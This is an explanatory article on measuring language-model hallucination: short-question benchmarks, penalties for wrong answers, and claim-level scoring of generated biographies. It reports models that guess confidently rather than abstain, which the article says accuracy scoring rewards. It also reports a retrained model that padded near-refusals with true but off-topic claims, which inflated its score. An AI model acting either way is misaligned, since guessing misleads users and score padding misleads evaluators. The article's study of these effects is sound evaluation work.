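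Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to stop a model from inventing facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the problem depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and very few are, so any model that produces such statements will almost certainly produce false ones, calibrated or not. More training data alone does not prevent this if the model still goes beyond it. To avoid inventing arbitrary facts, a model has to keep to those it has learned and otherwise decline to answer.

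The chatbots that Monperrus, Renze and Holmen used had all gone through further training, so the theorem sets no minimum for their errors. The chatbots could have declined to answer but often didn't. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They argue that such guessing persists partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, and they propose changing the scoring.

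How often a model declines to answer also affects what a reader can infer when it does answer. Suppose a model declines 70% of the time when it has no information about a person and 5% of the time when it has some. An answer then multiplies the odds that the model has information by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3, before anyone checks the details. If a model always answers, the fact that it wrote a biography is no evidence either way. A reader can therefore have more reason to trust a paragraph about Eikhaugen from one chatbot than the same paragraph from another.

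### Errors about well-documented people

The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to be wrong about facts repeated in its training text. Kalai and Vempala note that models therefore shouldn't invent books and articles, since even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the error may come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their example is an old type of model that uses only the previous two words. It completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the two are equally common, it will produce the wrong one of "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Current models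 use far more context, but one that stored two French software researchers in nearly the same way might still give one of them the other's supervisor.

Other explanations concern how a model retrieves what it has learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites research in which a common association outweighs the correct one as the model writes, and research on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a fact in one direction cannot state it in the other. Errors in the training text are another cause, but the theorem excludes them by assuming that every statement in that text is true.

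Bayes' rule also favours these explanations when the person is famous. Suppose a model names the wrong doctoral supervisor for Marie Curie. If a reader's odds that the model had information about her were 1,000 to 1 before the mistake, multiplying by the illustrative factor of 0.2 would still leave them at 200 to 1. For Eikhaugen, starting odds of 1 to 20 would fall to 1 to 100 after the same mistake.

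## Short factual questions about people and the option not to answer

A model that writes a biography can leave out details it would get wrong, so its number of errors depends partly on how much it writes. Short questions remove this problem. If a tester asks which university gave Marit Eikhaugen her doctorate, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it does not know. By asking hundreds of such questions about different people, the tester can measure how often the model does each. But what the results show about the model depends on which people the tester picks and how they count wrong answers.

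### Choosing the questions and the people

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the best-known set of short factual questions. It has about four thousand questions on many subjects, each written to have a single indisputable answer. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The question writers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so a model's error rate on SimpleQA doesn't show how often it is wrong on the questions people usually ask.

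SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues, is a set of 1,000 questions selected from SimpleQA. They removed questions that had wrong reference answers or repeated other questions, along with some questions on overrepresented topics. Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that never made a mistake would score only 97%.

The choice of people can matter even more. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts such as a person's occupation or place of birth. They took the facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Models did much worse on obscure subjects, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Those models are old, but Calderon and colleagues found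 that Gemini 3 Pro also recalled less from rarely visited pages. The same model could therefore score very differently on questions about Nobel laureates and questions about minor scientists.

### PersonQA and its error rates

OpenAI (2025) describes its internal test PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. The description is in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, a document about their safety tests. The card gives each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate" on PersonQA. It doesn't give the number of questions, the names of the people, how well known they are, the instructions to the models or the method of marking, so outsiders can't repeat the test or work out how many of the answers a model could guess.

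OpenAI did not give a formula for the hallucination rate either. It could be the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, or the share of its attempted answers that were wrong. A later OpenAI article by Kalai and colleagues uses "rate of hallucination" in the first sense, which favours that reading. On the second reading, o1, an earlier model in the comparison, would have answered only about 9% of all questions wrongly instead of 16%.

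The table uses the first reading and counts every question that a model got neither right nor wrong as an abstention. The first two rows are OpenAI's April 2025 figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| PersonQA | o3 | o1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 59% | 47% | 36% |
| Wrong (wrong-answer share) | 33% | 16% | 48% |
| Abstained | 8% | 37% | 16% |
| Wrong among attempted answers | 36% | 25% | 57% |
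| Wrong-when-unknown share | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Net score, with one point off per error | 26 | 31 | −12 |

For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and got 33 of those (36%) wrong. It abstained on the other 8, so it failed to answer 41 correctly, and 80% of those failures were wrong answers. This last figure is the wrong-when-unknown share, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. The word "unknown" is slightly inaccurate, because a model may have stored a fact and failed to recall it.

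Someone who has just received an answer needs to know how often attempted answers are wrong. Someone choosing a model may care more about the wrong-answer share, which also depends on how often the model abstains. The wrong-when-unknown share helps show whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly. All three measures are reasonable, but people who compare "hallucination rates" from different tests may be comparing different quantities.

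The measures can rank the same two models differently. The o3 model did better than o4-mini on wrong-answer share and on wrong answers among attempts. It did slightly worse on wrong-when-unknown share (80% against 75%), because it abstained on about a fifth of the questions it failed to get right, while o4-mini abstained on a quarter. Yet o3 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it's hard to think of a user who should have preferred o4-mini for its answers. The five-point gap may also be due to chance. If PersonQA had only 200 questions, the two percentages would be based on 82 and 128 questions, and a gap of that size would be unremarkable.

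Choosing between o3 and o1 is harder. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, but said the cause needed more research. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, then 12 of its 29 extra answers were right, or 41%. Blind guesses at birthdays or supervisors' names would be right far less often. So o3 may have had knowledge about these people that o1 lacked, or many of PersonQA's answers may be easy to guess, and nobody can tell which without seeing the questions.

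### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When models are scored on accuracy, they get one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers their score. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "September 10" when asked for a birthday it does not know. Over 3,650 such questions, it would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, yet still rank above a model that always said it did not know. Developers who train or select models for high accuracy therefore tend to get models that guess.

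The remedy is to take off points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention earns nothing. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a tester sets k/(1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

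k = t/(1 − t)

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. That threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty. If a model gives Bergen a 25% chance of being Eikhaugen's university, it should answer when the penalty is less than a third of a point and abstain when it is more.

This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated and its threshold for answering is based on the actual penalty. If the threshold is set for a nine-point penalty but an error loses only one point, the model will abstain on many questions it should have answered.

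No single penalty for wrong answers suits every purpose, since a wrong date does less harm in a pub quiz than in an obituary. On PersonQA, o3 scores higher than o1 if the penalty for each error is below about 0.7 points, and lower if it is larger. At a penalty of 0.7, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 41%, and 41% of o3's extra answers were right. Whether o3 improved on o1 therefore depends on whether a user wants extra answers that are right 41% of the time.

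Two other models differ much more sharply. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but per 100 questions it gave only two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini first.

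The two-point lead in accuracy means little, because o4-mini's own reported scores on SimpleQA differ by more than that. It scored 20% in the April system card, not 24%. With about four thousand questions, chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so OpenAI probably used different settings or another version of the model or the test.

With one point deducted per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. A program that always abstained would be useless, but it would score zero and beat both. It would do so partly because SimpleQA is difficult. On easier questions, a model would gain more by abstaining less.

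Wei and colleagues combined right answers and abstentions in another way, with an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all questions and the right answers among attempted ones. It works out as:

F = 2 × right / (1 + attempted)

Both quantities on the right-hand side are shares of all questions. One more answer raises the F-score (F) if its chance of being right is greater than F/2. The F-score therefore discourages wild guesses, but the confidence needed to gain from answering is never more than 50%, and it is lower for a weak model than for a strong one. On SimpleQA, o4-mini has an F-score of 0.24, so it would gain from any answer with more than a 12% chance of being right. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher, at 0.30. On PersonQA, o3 has a higher F-score than o1, at 0.61 against 0.58, although o1 leads when a point is deducted for each error.

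### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, has built a penalty into its own test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced this score:

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is "24.8", count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100. The models answer from memory, and the instructions include a statement that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. They don't specify that an error subtracts exactly one point, so a very cautious model might decline questions it had a 70% chance of answering correctly, and get a lower score as a result.

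The grader has to decide what counts as an abstention. In one example from its instructions, a model replies that it does not know who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the grader has to mark the reply as not attempted, although the reply clearly shows some relevant knowledge. Another example mistakenly accepts 1.75 metres as the height of a man whose reference height is 1.73 metres, which contradicts the instructions' own rule about the last significant figure.

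In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point per error, which would lower the confidence needed to answer from one half to one third. They also show that equally accurate models can differ in how often they guess. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but on the rest, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81% of the time. Grok 4 therefore scored about zero and GPT-5 about −10.

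The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which so many models answer correctly that they no longer separate good models from bad ones. It also removed the 600 questions it had published, since developers could have trained models on them. It then added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the change, models scored two points lower on average than on the old version, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48.

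Claude Fable 5.2 led by early December 2026, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives about 12% wrong answers. The table compares these results with those of Claude Opus 4.1, which led in November 2025. The wrong-when-unknown share for Opus 4.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

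| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 4.1 (v1, November 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1, December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36% | 79% |
| Wrong | about 31% | about 12% |
| Wrong-when-unknown share | 48% | about 57% |
| Score | 4.8 | 67 |

The comparison is rough because the two versions have different questions and graders. The newer model gave less than half as many wrong answers, but its "hallucination rate" was higher. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of questions a model gets wrong instead of abstaining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. Rounding can't explain the increase, because the published figures put Fable's rate between 51% and 63%. The model now answers most of the questions correctly, and on the few others it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains.

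The wrong-when-unknown share can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on nine, its wrong-when-unknown share is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If a new version correctly answers one of those nine and changes nothing else, the share rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though the new version is better. The score that takes one point off per error reflects the improvement, rising from 67 to 68.

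This affects a prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which does not use the score with the penalty. The index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the wrong-when-unknown share. With these weights, the old version of the imaginary model would contribute 10.04 points to the index and the improved version 10.00.

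A model can have a low wrong-when-unknown share and still know little. In the 2025 results, Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest shares, at 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions, more than it answered correctly. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis listed LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, as having the third-lowest share, at 8%. A small model can achieve this by abstaining on nearly everything it doesn't know, which is useful behaviour but is little evidence of how much it knows.

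Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests with penalties won't change much while the main rankings still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this by including AA-Omniscience in its main index. That index also gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions. On that test, models must state their confidence in each answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right, so a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention.

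AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, so it is also not a test about people. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, and another is about the type of error that a line of JavaScript produces. The facts come from authoritative publications. Fable's score of 67 therefore doesn't show how it would do on questions about minor scientists. The ranking of models may not carry over either, because in 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

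### Lucky guesses that still earn points

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guesses that are likely to be wrong, but not easy ones. A model with no training data about Marit Eikhaugen may still assign a 95% probability, based on her name, to her having been born in Norway. Even if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering gains half a point on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5). The model would be right to answer, since its confidence is justified, but a correct answer would not be evidence that it had learned anything about Eikhaugen.

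With harder questions, a tester can at least estimate how many of the right answers were lucky. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about where Norwegian scientists took their doctorates and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it guesses blindly whenever it does not know, and a quarter of those guesses are right, then the 40 wrong answers are three quarters of its guesses. It therefore guessed about 53 times, was right by luck about 13 times, and knew about 47 of the answers.

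The penalty formula gives the same result. With t set to 25%, the success rate of a blind guess, each error subtracts a third of a point, so the score is 60 − 40/3, or about 47. Blind guessing then adds nothing on average, so the score estimates how many answers the model knew.

The estimate needs a guessing baseline, and OpenAI's system card gives none for PersonQA. The estimate also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but a model that knows Eikhaugen's field and decade can guess her university better than one that knows only her name. Even with a perfect baseline, the tester would learn only that about 13 of the 60 right answers were lucky. If the model correctly said that Eikhaugen earned her doctorate in Gothenburg, the tester could not tell from the score whether that answer was a lucky guess.

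## Counting true and false claims in whole biographies

When a model writes a whole biography, it chooses which facts to include, whereas with short questions the tester chooses them. The usual measure of how often the model gets these facts right is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure factual precision that OpenAI and others later adapted.

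### How FActScore marks a biography

Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, spread evenly over categories so that the sample ranged from famous to obscure. They measured obscurity by how often a person appears in training text. They prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name, and used rules to filter out answers in which the model declined to respond.

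InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, then split each biography into atomic claims, and paid annotators corrected the split. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 claims each, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. A second group of annotators checked every claim against the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. An irrelevant claim often depends on an earlier false one. For example, if a model invents a prize for Marit Eikhaugen, the prize's founding year has nothing to do with her.

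For a biography y, a list A of its claims and a source C, the score is:

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's FActScore is the share of claims it gets right in each biography, averaged over all the biographies it wrote, leaving out the people it declined to describe. Each biography has the same weight, whatever its length. If a model gets 9 of 10 claims right about one person and 10 of 40 about another, its score is the average of 90% and 25%, or 57.5%, although only 19 of its 50 claims (38%) are right.

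The paragraph about Eikhaugen can serve as an example. Suppose that Wikipedia had this article about her:

> Marit Eikhaugen (born 1948) is a Norwegian marine biologist known for her research on cold-water corals. She took her doctorate at the University of Gothenburg in 1979.

| Claim in the chatbot's paragraph | Article | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Eikhaugen was born in 1948 | Agrees | Supported |
| Eikhaugen is Norwegian | Agrees | Supported |
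| Eikhaugen is a marine biologist | Agrees | Supported |
| Eikhaugen is known for her work on cold-water corals | Agrees | Supported |
| Eikhaugen grew up in Tromsø | Silent | Not supported |
| Eikhaugen took her doctorate at the University of Bergen | Contradicts | Not supported |
| Eikhaugen took her doctorate in 1979 | Agrees | Supported |

Five of the seven claims have support, so the paragraph scores 71%. The claim about Tromsø lowers the score as much as the one about Bergen, even though Eikhaugen may well have grown up in Tromsø. The claim about her nationality raises it as much as the one about corals, though a model could guess only her nationality from her name.

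A biography consisting only of "Marit Eikhaugen is Norwegian" would score 100%, because FActScore does not measure factual recall, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the text. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate paragraph about Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession. They recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score.

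### What the human checkers found in 2023

The annotators marked biographies from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search engine PerplexityAI. The last row of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used search | No | No | Yes |
| Wrote a biography | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
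| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision without irrelevant claims | 49% | 65% | 85% |

The average ChatGPT biography therefore contained about 20 supported claims and 14 others. All three systems are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the patterns in the errors are of more lasting interest.

ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Some of this fall may be because obscure people tend to have short Wikipedia articles, and a true claim that the article omits counts against the model. PerplexityAI could look people up, but its precision was still half as high for the rarest people as for the most frequently mentioned. Short articles might explain part of that drop, but the search may also have returned the wrong pages. Even the rarest people in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so the test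 didn't measure precision for people without one, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a biography, so a correct first sentence is poor evidence that the last one is correct. Min and colleagues suggest this is because early claims, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training text, and because one mistake leads to others. Early claims are probably also easier to guess.

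Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" claims by cause. Single sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, PerplexityAI described the baseball player Eric Hacker as a league's Pitcher of the Year when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. Another seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because it didn't mention something, such as an actor's donations to charity. Five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. Fewer than half of the 30 were therefore plainly false, but this sample is too small to give the proportion for ChatGPT, and it comes from a system with search.

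The citations did not help identify the errors. PerplexityAI attached a citation to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Replacing the human checkers

Checking one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It finds relevant Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model with the passages, a claim, and the question "True or False?" A stricter variant also hides each word of the claim in turn, estimates how likely that word is, and accepts the claim only if it passes both tests.

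Min and colleagues report that the automatic version's average score differs from the human one by less than 2%, but this holds only with the best variant for each system. The strict variant, using a small Llama model, gave ChatGPT 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. But it gave PerplexityAI 61.6%, ten points too low, and a different variant came closest to the human figure for that system. Someone testing a new model has no human scores with which to choose the best variant. The two variants that Min and colleagues recommend still ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores for a larger set of models were almost perfectly correlated with each other.

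A grader that wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones still gets the right average score, because the errors cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the Llama model did, but its averages were too high because most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. An automatic score can therefore be good enough to compare models but unreliable for identifying which sentences in a biography are false.

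Without the Wikipedia passages, the method accepted far too many claims. Judging from memory, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the claims in biographies it had written, while humans had found support for only 58%. It accepted 82% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, while humans had found support for 42.5%. Pasting a biography back into a chatbot with search turned off and asking whether it is true repeats this experiment with a newer model.

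Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score biographies that 12 models wrote of another 500 people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and declined less often. It therefore produced about 70% more claims per person, both supported and unsupported. Someone who saw only the precision scores might conclude that the two models knew about the same amount.

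### Starting from a list of facts

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues instead started with known facts about computer scientists and checked whether a model's biography agreed with each one. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on biographies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists. It measures the share of all biography-fact pairs in which the two are consistent.

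This method can't detect most inventions. If a model gives Eikhaugen a prize she never won, the list of known facts probably contains nothing that conflicts with it. FActScore, by contrast, would mark the prize as unsupported. But a list of facts can reveal what a biography leaves out, if the grader counts omissions as failures. Suppose the list has four facts about Eikhaugen: her birth year, her work on corals, her Gothenburg doctorate and her supervisor's name. The chatbot's paragraph agrees with two, contradicts one and omits one. It scores 50% if omissions count as failures and 75% if only contradictions do.

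Cowen-Breen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair five times and treated the majority judgment as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the biographies, but using the same model for both tasks matters less here than it did with ChatGPT, because the judge was given the correct fact and only had to compare two texts. They cite Du and colleagues, who found that such majority votes agree with human annotators more than 95% of the time. That finding predates Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it supports the voting procedure more than this judge.

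Their main purpose was to make such tests cheaper, and they built on a technique that corrects the bias of an automatic grader. A cheap grader marks a large number of items, and a better one marks a few of the same kind:

estimate = cheap grader's average on the many + average of (better mark − cheap mark) on the few

Suppose a cheap grader finds 5,000 pairs to be 80% consistent. On another 250 pairs that both graders have marked, the cheap one gives 82% and the better one 76%. The cheap grader's score on that sample is six points too high, so we subtract six points from 80% and estimate that 74% of the 5,000 are consistent. Min and colleagues could have removed most of the ten-point error for PerplexityAI by having people mark a sample of its biographies and making the same correction.

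The cheap grader in the biography experiment was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. It worked alone or as two or three copies that debated each pair for up to two rounds. Adding another copy improved accuracy more than adding another round. Cowen-Breen and colleagues' method, which chooses how often to use each cheap option, gave more precise estimates than the alternatives at every budget they tried.

### OpenAI's grader with a web browser

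OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that uses FActScore's requests for biographies but marks the responses differently. The model o3 first lists all the factual claims in a biography that are relevant to the request. Other instances of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, search the web and mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI ran the test with search turned off for the models being tested, and again with search turned on for five of them. The table gives the error rates from OpenAI's charts, as shares of all claims.

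| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | – |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

OpenAI also gave the same models questions from LongFact, which call for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. Every model made more errors in the biographies than in these answers. Without search, o4-mini got 2.3% of its claims about concepts wrong, compared with 37.7% of its claims about people. This difference fits Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts.

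In OpenAI's figures with search, o4-mini did slightly better than o3, although it had done much worse from memory.

On SimpleQA, a test made up of short questions, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini were almost equally accurate, so they seem to have known about as much as each other. Yet the error rate in o4-mini's biographies was ten times as high. gpt-5-thinking answered more than twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly as gpt-5-thinking-mini (55% against 22%), but had the same error rate in biographies. SimpleQA is only a rough measure of what the models know about the people in FActScore, but these differences are large enough to suggest that the error rate in a biography depends less on how much a model knows than on whether it states only what it knows.

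### Why the 2023 and 2025 figures are not comparable

The figures of 42% for ChatGPT in 2023 and 4% for gpt-5-thinking in 2025 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the share of wrong claims fell. Models surely improved in those two years.

Min and colleagues accepted only what Wikipedia supports, while o3 could search the whole web. If a local newspaper once mentioned Eikhaugen's childhood in Tromsø, the claim about it would be unsupported in the first test and true in the second. If o3 found nothing, it could mark the claim as unsure, an option that FActScore lacks. If unsure claims didn't count as errors, the paragraph's error rate would fall from two claims in seven (29%) to one in seven (14%). OpenAI's grader also lists only relevant claims, whereas irrelevant ones lower a FActScore. People did the checking in 2023, while a language model, which makes its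 own mistakes, did it in 2025. Comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking is much safer, because both went through the same procedure.

Unverifiable claims can make a large difference to a model's score. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, asked small models what they knew about 500 subjects of Wikipedia articles, not all of them people. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into claims, and each claim was marked as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. For Baguettotron-600M, one of PleIAs's own models, the article supported 42% of the claims, contradicted 11% and was inconclusive on 47%. The model's precision is 79% if inconclusive claims are excluded and 42% if they count as failures.

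The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two models. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini beat Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B by 77% to 66% on the first measure but lost by 30% to 32% on the second, because nearly two thirds of Phi-4-mini's claims were inconclusive. Vague or obscure claims are hard to contradict, so a measure that leaves them out favours a model that makes many of them.

*It's All Training* also tested what precision shows about knowledge. PleIAs had trained its models on text generated from a fixed set of about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, so it could test them on 600 subjects whose articles were not in the set. Its largest model abstained on 67% of these new subjects, compared with 20% of the ones it had trained on. When it answered, its precision, ignoring inconclusive claims, was 62% on the new subjects and 82% on the others. This difference is good evidence that precision depends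 on what a model has learned.

But 62% is high for subjects whose articles the model had never seen. Other articles may have mentioned some of them, and the model presumably guessed about the rest from their names and from what is usually true of similar subjects. It also attempted only a third of the subjects, probably the easier ones. Someone who saw only that 62% of a model's checkable claims were right might conclude that it knew the subject fairly well. Testers therefore need a guessing baseline to interpret a precision score for whole descriptions, just as they do for single questions.

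### Errors in real conversations

Requests for biographies are only a small part of what people ask chatbots. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also tested its models, with search available, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checked the responses for major and minor errors. The share of wrong claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. In the same comparisons, the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking and 44% lower for gpt-5-main.

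These figures are relative, so a 65% reduction could mean a drop from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives absolute figures from OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2. In tests on similar prompts, about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%.

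Even when the error rate per claim is low, many long answers can contain an error. If each claim has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a biography with 30 claims has a 28% chance of containing at least one error. The 7.3% figure is lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps because many responses are short or errors tend to occur together. It is also an average over all conversations, and the rate varies by subject. Answers about obscure people probably have a much higher error rate than answers about recipes.

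OpenAI had people judge some of the claims its grader had judged, and the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The sample probably contained an unusual number of doubtful claims. When only a few per cent of claims are wrong, checkers agree more often than this unless they are very unreliable. The check is therefore better evidence that the errors the grader reports are real than that the grader rarely misses errors.

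Recent OpenAI system cards use a different set of conversations. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It reports how often a new model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show the same single entry under hallucinations. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI carried out its tests.

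OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing conversations this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions. On a test made up of the first model's mistakes, the first model will fail often and the second only about 5% of the time. If users had flagged errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison favours Astra for the same reason. The size of an improvement also varies with the questions. Professor R's *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on questions about medicine, law and finance, but 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations.

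For biographies, flagged conversations have another weakness because users can flag only the errors they notice. Holmen knew at once that he had not murdered his sons, but a stranger who reads that Eikhaugen took her doctorate in Bergen has no reason to doubt it. The most plausible errors are therefore the least likely to enter the test.

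## What changes when the same biographies are scored differently

Min and colleagues and OpenAI tested different models and counted claims differently, so we can't tell from their published scores how much it matters whether the grader checks Wikipedia or the whole web. To measure the effect of one such choice, the same biographies have to be scored in several ways. Amatya, Setty and colleagues did this for about 490 biographies from each of six models in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

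One of the six models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The other five were copies of it, each trained further with a different method. The inventors of each method had reported that it made answers more factual. Amatya and colleagues scored all the biographies with VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). It extracts only checkable claims, runs a web search for each, and uses a language model to check whether the results support it.

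### Irrelevant claims

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the retrained models replied that it might not have information about him. It then wrote about garden designers in general, saying that they consider the climate and soil. More than 93% of the claims in this answer had support. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead. In both cases the model had nearly abstained, but VeriScore counted true statements about something else in its favor.

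Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request, then rescored the biographies without the irrelevant claims.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, all claims | Precision, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
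| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

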